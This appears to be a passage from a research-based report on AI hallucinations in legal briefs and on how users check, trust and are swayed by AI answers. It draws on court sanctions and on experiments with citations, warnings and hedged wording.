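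In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, punished two lawyers for citing nonexistent cases and misrepresenting the record. It fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026). The fines alone totaled six times the penalty in *Mata*.

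Three weeks later, in *United States v. Farris* (2026), Sixth Circuit judges questioned passages in a brief, although the authorities cited in those passages were all real. The court had appointed Steven Howe, a lawyer of 40 years, to represent a man appealing his sentence for drug crimes. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", which was the judges' first clue that AI had been used.

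The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also claimed that in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, the court had reversed the kind of sentence increase Farris was challenging, when the court had actually upheld it.

The judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". His client, who had done nothing wrong in the matter, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

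Courts still consider how lawyers respond when someone questions their citations. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief that AI had largely written, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). The legal-data company Vaquill quotes the judges as writing they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

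### Three errors, from easiest to hardest to catch

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese*, in the *Mata* filing | Look up the citation |
| The case exists, but the quotation is false | The words attributed to *Washington* in Howe's brief | Open the case and search for the words |
| The case exists, but it does not support the point or a later court has overruled it | *Washington* again, since the court upheld the increase | Read the case and check what later courts decided |

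Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, but judging whether a case supports a point can take much longer and requires legal knowledge. Even a careful check can miss an error. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe an answer about abortion law from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. The answer applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, but it cited a different case that discussed *Casey* and had not been overruled. A lawyer who followed the link would have found a real case, marked as still valid, that described the standard.

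Some courts now require lawyers to vouch for their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This clearly covers invented cases and false quotations, but it may not cover a real, correctly quoted case that a later court has overruled.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

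Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested whether tools made for lawyers avoid such errors. These tools use RAG to draw on legal databases. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

The team registered 202 questions before the test, so it could not later select the ones that the tools got wrong:

- 80 were general legal research questions, including some from bar exams.
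- 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions about overruled cases or disagreements between courts.
- 30 asked for simple facts about cases.
- 22 contained a false assumption about the law.

People with legal expertise graded every answer. Another grader, who worked only from the written criteria, gave the same overall verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations for key points counted as incomplete. The last column below excludes incomplete answers.

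| Tool and test date | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, March–April 2024 | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, May 2024 | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI, March–April 2024 | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | About half |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI had similar overall rates of hallucination, but lawyers had much more reason to trust a complete answer from Lexis+ AI. GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its rate.

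Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination (1 − 0.79^(350/219)). Length therefore explains less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 45%.

The causes also differed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. In one case, Westlaw's tool had the right passage but presented a statement by the defendant, the company behind *Second Life*, as the court's view.

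The questions were deliberately challenging, so these rates do not show how often the tools were wrong in everyday use. The rates are also old. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) urges caution because the tested versions appear outdated. In June 2026, UNC Law Library still gave 17% to 33% as the rate for legal research systems. LLRX's review from February reports that newer models generally do better, but its rates for these legal tools also come from the 2024 test.

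Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, so *Farris* shows that a tool sold to lawyers could still produce false quotations more than a year after the test. One brief cannot show how often this happens. Lawyers who use such a tool must therefore either check every claim, which uses up much of the time the tool saves, or accept a risk they cannot measure.

### When courts disagree

The law ranks its sources, so lawyers can't settle a conflict between courts by counting how many sources support each side. A US Supreme Court decision on federal law binds every American court. A decision of a regional federal appeals court binds only the federal trial courts in its region, or circuit. If two circuits disagree, a trial judge in each must follow that circuit's rule until the Supreme Court settles the question.

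An answer that gives only one circuit's rule can therefore be right in one city and wrong in another. Suppose a lawyer in Texas gets a rule from a California case that is real, correctly quoted and still valid in California. The citation would pass all the checks in the table above. But if the appeals court for Texas has rejected the rule, the judge must reject it too, and the lawyer may have advised the client to bring a hopeless case.

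Magesh and colleagues found a similar error when they asked about gun ownership in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law could bar a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a firearm. The article it cited described this federal ban but added that the Fifth Circuit had found it unconstitutional, which the answer left out. In June 2024, after the test, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision, so the tool's answer would now be correct.

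Lexis+ AI made the opposite error on a question about employees who claim that an employer punished them for taking medical leave. It answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what these employees must prove, and cited courts on both sides. But one of the cited cases was a recent Eleventh Circuit decision that overrode the older lower-court decisions, so presenting both sides created a false balance.

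The way lawyers ask questions can make one-sided answers more likely. Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue for his client's position. Advocates naturally ask for this, but they also need to know which cases the other side will cite. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca had asked whether Schwartz had come across any contrary precedent.

### What the case count leaves out

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the most widely cited list of these incidents. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content made up by AI. It leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each entry is one decision, so *Mata* counts once despite its many false citations.

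The list had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10. Vaquill analyzed the 1,492 US entries:

| Who relied on the false material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | About 20 | About 1% |

Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI, so the split doesn't show that people without lawyers are more careless. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

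US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Some of the rise probably comes from wider use of AI, and judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting false citations. If AI use tripled and the chance of detection doubled, the count would rise sixfold even if lawyers were no more careless than before.

The count also can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many filings were prepared with AI. If US lawyers had used AI for 100,000 filings in 2026, the 361 entries would be about one in 280, or about one in 2,800 if they had used it for a million. Neither figure would include errors that nobody noticed, and Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025).

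People probably miss different kinds of errors from the ones they catch. Invented citations are the most common type in the recorded cases, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), but they are the easiest to detect. Suppose filings contained equal numbers of invented and misrepresented cases, and courts caught 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The record would then contain nine invented cases for every misrepresented one.

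## How often users check, and what makes them check

If a lawyer cites an invented case, opposing counsel will probably point it out. Someone who reads the wrong opening year for a museum has no opponent to do this, so the error goes unnoticed unless the reader checks. Browsing records show part of what people do after reading an AI answer, and experiments have tested what prompts them to check.

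### What people click after an AI summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on 900 US adults who agreed to install an app that tracks their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Pew looked at what each person did immediately after seeing the results page:

| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
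|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site (the remainder) | 65% | 69% |

Clicks are a poor measure of verification, although many people cite the 1% as proof that almost nobody verifies AI answers. Some users may open a summary's link just to read more about the subject. A user who doubts the summary may search again in different words or go straight to a site they trust, and Pew would have put both actions in the last row.

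Pew may also have missed some clicks on summary links. It reran the searches between one and seven weeks later to see which produced a summary, and it collected no more than three links from each summary. If a user clicked a fourth link, or one that had disappeared by the April rerun, Pew would have counted the click as going to another site.

The fall from 15% to 8% is even harder to interpret. Without a summary, people usually open a page to get the answer. If a summary gives them the answer, they can skip that visit, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that they check less.

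The two groups of searches also differ. Aral and colleagues found that Google gave an AI answer to 60% of questions but only 12% of navigational searches, in which people type the name of a site they want to visit. Suppose that people click a result after 30% of navigational searches and 6% of all others, and that summaries have no effect on clicking. If navigational searches make up 10% of the searches with summaries and 40% of those without, the click rates will be:

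- With summaries: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 6% = 8.4%
- Without summaries: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 6% = 15.6%

That is almost exactly the gap Pew found. Summaries probably reduce clicks, but to measure by how much, researchers would need to show people results for the same searches with and without them.

### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six hard multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 and could search the web, was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could ask it more, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. To record checks wherever people made them, the researchers used a browser extension that logged the pages participants visited.

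The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the visits to pages other than AI tools. A study that counted only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all the checking.

Most participants checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two visited at least one non-AI page for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. However, 115 said that they checked under certain conditions, so surveys that ask people how they verify answers may make them look more selective than they are.

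These rates are probably higher than in everyday life. Every answer had a search button below it, participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, and they knew the extension was logging their visits. Opening Google's results page also counted as a visit, even if the participant read nothing further.

People were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. They were more likely to visit a website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just checked several answers and found them wrong.

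Visiting more websites did not make participants more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because the researchers picked the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. A page that correctly describes mosquitoes as the deadliest animals would seem to confirm the wrong answer, although the question was about one animal. Participants said they mainly looked for agreement between sources, which fails when the sources share a mistake.

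People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, and Yazan and colleagues recommend the practice. But participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted AI tools more than they usually did. The overall difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than the consulting itself.

### What makes people want to check

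AI companies often add a note under answers reminding users to check them. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues tested whether such reminders work. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers about the 2024 European elections and varied the topic, the accuracy, the disclaimer and the cited sources. Participants then chose which answers they would verify.

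In one experiment, neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose an answer for checking. People were more likely to choose an answer they already doubted, and less likely to choose one that cited a highly credible source. Relying on a credible source is sensible if it supports the answer, but readers can find that out only by opening it. The experiment measured what people said they would verify, and actual checking takes more effort than choosing an answer in a survey.

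Doubt is a reasonable trigger for checking, but the user has to notice something odd first, as Stephen Punwasi did with Google's answer about Hulk Hogan.

### A chatbot that recommended ginger

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether giving people an easy way to check the AI's answers would make them more skeptical. They told 477 US adults that the study was a trial of a new AI health assistant, which then gave the participants false information. It claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry's (2026) *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Pennsylvania State University, where Sundar works.

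The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a more or less conversational version of the assistant. The more conversational one greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. These details come from Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an account in a Russian online newspaper. Participants also got one of four verification options:

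- no option to verify
- a cue that did not let them check anything
- a button they had to click before they could continue
- a button they could click or ignore

People trusted the conversational version more, even when it was badly wrong. The conversational style weakened their assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment, but Век reports that it did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that participants agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from a warm, emoji-using chatbot than from a neutral one, though they checked the two chatbots about equally often.

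Of the 122 people who could choose whether to click, 61 (50%) did, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The cue alone made little difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button.

The two news accounts disagree about the cue. McVerry describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes a "check this information" button that did not work. If McVerry is right, a warning alone did little to reduce trust. If Век is right, the experiment shows only that a broken button does little, and a warning icon might have a larger or smaller effect.

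Lower trust among people who chose to click does not by itself show that checking reduced their trust. Suppose half the participants are skeptics who rate the assistant 4 out of 7 and half are believers who rate it 6. If only the skeptics click and checking has no effect, the clickers' average will still be 2 points lower than the non-clickers'. A fair comparison would be between everyone who was offered the button and a similar group who weren't. In this example, both groups would average 5.

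The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to click it. It is therefore the better test of what checking does, while the optional button better shows how many people choose to check. Half is probably too high an estimate for ordinary searches, though, because clicking a button that leads straight to a verification page is much easier than opening several sources and finding the relevant passages.

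The assistant's information was always false, so the experiment couldn't show whether checking helps people tell good answers from bad ones. A check that made people distrust every answer would have looked just as successful, even though it would be a bad feature in a product that is right nine times out of ten.

### Cognitive surrender

People can also check an answer by thinking it through, but Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that AI users often skip this step too. They call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from handing over a specific task while continuing to think, as people do with a calculator.

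Their three experiments used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each question, the researchers secretly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

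| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure exaggerates how much harm the chatbot did. People working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer, so many who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of that harm. If the chatbot affected only the 53% of cases in which people consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

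Shaw and Nave also tested ways to change this behavior. A 30-second limit made people less accurate but had little effect on how often they followed wrong advice. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart.

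The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Feedback is harder to reproduce in ordinary searches, because people seldom find out that an answer was wrong. Both also made people more accurate without the chatbot, so some of the improvement probably came from trying harder.

Cognitive surrender can still improve accuracy on average. Averaging the last two rows of the table gives 51%, so people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time did slightly better than people working alone. If the chatbot had been wrong only 9% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 67% right (0.91 × 71.0 + 0.09 × 31.5). Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. Users still need to decide which answers are worth checking.

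### When a check is worth a minute

Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. Nobody can check all of them. A simple rule is that a check pays if:

error probability × chance that the check finds the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

The first two terms matter because a check prevents a loss only when the answer is wrong and the check reveals it. Google's AI Overviews were wrong on 9% of the questions in Oumi's February 2026 audit. If a check takes one minute and catches half of all errors, it pays when:

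0.09 × 0.5 × loss > 1 minute, so loss > 1 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 22 minutes

For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, 22 minutes is worth about $11. By this rule, the release date of a TV season is seldom worth checking, while the dose of a medicine or a case cited in a court filing nearly always is. Checking rarely could therefore be reasonable if most searches are about things that hardly matter. The 9% comes from deliberately difficult questions, so it will be too high for many everyday searches and too low for some contested ones.

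The rule also shows what people lose by always or never checking. Suppose someone reads ten AI answers in a day. A mistake in any of nine of them would waste 2 minutes, and a mistake in the tenth would waste 5 hours.

| Habit | Time spent checking | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Always check | 10 min | 14.3 min | 4.3 min |
| Check only the tenth answer | 1 min | 13.5 min | 12.5 min |

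Always checking is better than never checking here, but checking only the important answer gains almost three times as much.

The rule leaves out losses that fall on other people. The researchers who cited the bixonimania preprints without reading them saved time, but they also harmed their readers. People who publish, advise or represent others should therefore check more than their own losses would justify.

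### How a hidden conflict distorts the sum

Users have to guess how likely an AI answer is to be wrong, and they guess too low when the answer hides a disagreement between sources. Suppose someone planning next year's festival reads in an AI answer that 40,000 people attended the last one. The answer links to a newspaper and to a travel site that copied the newspaper's figure, but it omits the town council's figure of 25,000. The two figures are equally likely to be right, so the chance of error is 50%, but the planner might estimate it at 2% because the two linked sources agree.

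| Situation | Error probability | Chance that the check finds the error | Cost of the check | Pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner assumes a typical answer | 9% | 50% | 1 min | 22 min |
| Planner is reassured by two matching links | 2% | 50% | 1 min | 100 min |
| In reality, opening either link | 50% | 0% | 1 min | Never pays |
| In reality, searching for other counts | 50% | 80% | 5 min | 12.5 min |

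If a wrong figure would waste an hour of the planner's time, the reassured planner won't check, because 60 minutes is below the apparent threshold of 100 minutes. Yet a five-minute search for other counts would save 24 minutes on average (0.5 × 0.8 × 60). Opening the links would save no time, because both pages give 40,000. The 24-minute saving assumes that the planner can avoid the loss after finding the council's figure, for example by calling the council to ask how it counted.

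When the links don't support an answer, the user spends time on them and still doesn't know whether the answer is right. Some users may then reject it, which is often a mistake. In Oumi's February audit, 91 of every 100 Overviews were correct, but about 51 of those had at least one claim that the links did not fully support. A reader who rejected every Overview without full support would reject those 51 and at most 9 wrong ones, so at least 85% of the rejected answers would be correct. A reader who checked only the main fact would do better, because some of the unsupported claims were side remarks.

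The right-hand side of the rule should include the time spent on these false alarms. If a check wrongly casts doubt on 20% of correct answers, and each false alarm takes five minutes to resolve, false alarms add an average of 0.91 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.91 minutes, to each check. A one-minute check then takes 1.91 minutes on average, and the smallest loss that justifies checking rises from 22 minutes to about 42. Better links would therefore make checking worthwhile for more answers, even if the answers were no more accurate.

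## What citations and uncertainty displays do to trust

Links and warnings can affect readers who never act on them. Links suggest that an answer has support, even if nobody opens them, and a colored highlight on one sentence may make readers doubt the whole text. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured these effects in an experiment with 4,927 US adults.

### One text, six displays

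In January 2024, the two MIT researchers saved Google's AI answers to nine queries. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change. That spring, they randomly assigned each participant to one of six displays and asked them to rate all nine answers. The answers were worded the same in every display.

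Trust was the average of five ratings from 1 to 7, for how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased an answer seemed. The table compares five of the displays with the sixth, a plain AI answer without links:

| Display | Trust | Willingness to share | Seconds on the page | Clicks on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 | −0.57 |
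| Clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 | +0.33 |
| Colored highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 | −0.41 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 | −0.43 |
| Google's explanation of how its AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 | −0.44 |

These effects are small. References raised the average by one-eleventh of a point, and highlighting lowered it by one-sixth of a point.

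Some of these effects may also be due to chance. Each person rated nine answers, and the main analysis treats those ratings as independent. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, in which they reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance would produce effects as large. For trust, the reshuffled data almost never showed an effect as large as that of highlighting, and showed one as large as that of references 3% of the time. They showed a gap as large as the one between AI answers and ordinary results 27% of the time. The evidence that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results is therefore weak, although people were more willing to share the text when they thought it did not come from AI.

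The helpfulness figures had no effect on average because high and low ones canceled out. The researchers picked the percentages at random, yet people rated answers 0.21 points lower when the stated share of users who found them helpful was 5% to 35% than when it was 65% to 95%. That difference in trust was more than twice the effect of adding references.

### Links that lead nowhere

For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also made a version with one bad reference. In five the link was broken, and in two it led to an irrelevant page. People rated these answers 0.02 points lower than the versions with valid links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 0.05, roughly half of what references added. Only one link per answer was bad, so the result doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

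Readers can't notice a broken link unless they click it, and few seem to have done so. The pages averaged a little over eight clicks, including six for the ratings. If every extra click in the references group opened a link, people opened about one link for every three answers. Even this estimate is shaky, because three of the groups without links averaged about 0.4 fewer clicks than the plain-answer group, which also had no links, so something other than opening sources affected the click counts.

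The other two answers needed no tampering because they already contained mistakes by Google. The answer on how governments fight inflation included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the cited article's title alone revealed the error.

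### What the colors meant

Li and Aral added the highlighting themselves, based on what they found online, although they describe it as showing how confident the AI was. They marked statements with valid references in green and claims with conflicting evidence in orange. Participants learned that green meant Google had probably found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant.

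Some answers had both colors and others only orange. The paper reports that highlighting lowered trust in both versions, but the averages in its supplement point to a different conclusion. The highlighting group's ratings were 0.157 points below those for plain answers, and answers with only orange scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colors. If each version made up about half of the answers, the effects relative to a plain answer were:

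- both colors: −0.157 + 0.338/2 ≈ +0.01
- only orange: −0.157 − 0.338/2 ≈ −0.33

Adding green highlighting therefore seems to have canceled nearly all of the loss. No one saw answers with only green highlighting, so the experiment also can't support the abstract's claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low.

Lower trust in the orange-only answers may have been the right reaction, since the marked claims were in dispute. People also spent about 10% less time on highlighted answers, which seems to suggest less careful reading, but those answers had no links, so readers who learned that a claim was doubtful had no source to open.

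### Why lower trust is not better judgment

A display improves judgment if people reject more of the wrong answers and no more of the right ones. A fall in average trust, like the one in the experiment with the ginger chatbot, can't show whether this has happened.

Take a question with two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. If the system is right with probability p, and people accept a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones, then:

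share of correct decisions = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

The invented displays below show how the result depends on the system's accuracy. The 91% is the rate Oumi measured for Google's AI Overviews in February 2026.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions, system 91% accurate | Correct decisions, system 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90% | 80% | 83.7% | 55.0% |
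| Warning on every answer | 80% | 70% | 75.5% | 55.0% |
| Warning mainly on wrong answers | 88% | 50% | 84.6% | 69.0% |
| Links that reassure everyone | 95% | 90% | 87.4% | 52.5% |

The warning on every answer reduces overreliance (accepting wrong answers), but it never improves decisions here and makes them much worse when the system is usually right. The targeted warning improves decisions a great deal when the system is wrong half the time, but by less than a percentage point when the system is 91% accurate. At that accuracy, a warning improves decisions only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong answers by more than about ten times as much as the rate for right ones (0.91 ÷ 0.09).

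Reassuring links even improve decisions at 91% accuracy, though people then catch only one error in ten. The missed errors could outweigh the improvement if they are about medicines. Li and Aral did not ask participants to make decisions, and most of their questions have no agreed answer, so their results don't fit in this table.

### Choosing a car with GPT-3.5

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in the spring of 2023 to imagine running a delivery service and choose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that gave answers without sources.

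The fifth and last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool tended to give the car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats folded down.

| | Ordinary search | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

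For the last pair of vehicles, all 27 people who got a wrong answer from the tool chose the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who got a correct answer chose the right one. None of the 27 asked again, even though the tool had reported an oddly small cargo space for a large SUV. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so those who received false information seem not to have noticed.

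A second experiment, with 120 people, tested highlighting. It used the older GPT-3 because the researchers needed the probability that the model assigned to each number it wrote. Numbers with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red, and in one version the others appeared in green.

| Display | Correct choices on the hard pair | Rated reliability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% | 4.1 |
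| Only red | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

The warnings worked because people reacted to them selectively. Among participants whose first query asked for the full comparison, 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, whether the first answer was right or wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 (21%) did so after a right answer and 15 of 31 (48%) after a wrong one. The highlighting therefore caused some unnecessary checking, but much more checking of answers that were wrong.

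The study's design made this success easier. The researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first about the hard pair, so people who asked again usually got the right figures. A real model may repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did when the lawyer in the *Mata* case asked whether its invented cases were real. The incorrect measurements were also likely to be marked in red. An error made with high confidence would have appeared in green, and might have been harder to spot than one with no color.

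### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A system can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When it hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it and agreed with its answers less often. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some.

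Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two wordings work differently, because a real effect can miss significance by chance. But if impersonal hedges are weaker, readers may pay less attention to "it's not clear" when sources conflict, even where it is the accurate description, as it is for the festival with two attendance figures.

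Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with each of many phrases:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

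People relied more on an answer with no stated confidence ("I would answer it's") than on one that began "I'm pretty sure". A system that states its confidence only sometimes could make its other answers seem more reliable than they are. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. The phrases came from a simulated trivia task rather than real model answers.

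Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* draws on the medical experiment to recommend that designers use first-person hedges. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Hedges help only if they appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong, and models have some of the information needed to put them there. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with readers' estimates of the chance that it was right. The readers saw only the answer and the model's usual explanation.

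The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings would score 0.50, and ratings that were always higher for right answers than for wrong ones would score 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
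| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and they usually thought the models were more accurate than they were. To measure this, the researchers grouped the answers by how confident readers were in them, calculated the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose readers give 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are, and give 40 others a 50% chance, and half are right. The average gap is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0, or 18 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the average gap was about 29 points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

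In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied both the hedging and the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did about as well at this with a nine-word sentence that gave only the answer and the model's level of certainty.

The researchers then tested what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the cases in which it happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system whose wording always matched, and people using one might learn to rely on its hedges more or might stop noticing them.

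However, better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants could tell that an answer was unreliable, but they did not have a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, who also tested medical hedges, worked with Vaughan and colleagues on *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine. Their average confidence in those nine cases was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with a correct answer.

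Checking sources often helped. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant believed it until they checked the sources and found the mistake. In two rounds of questions, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

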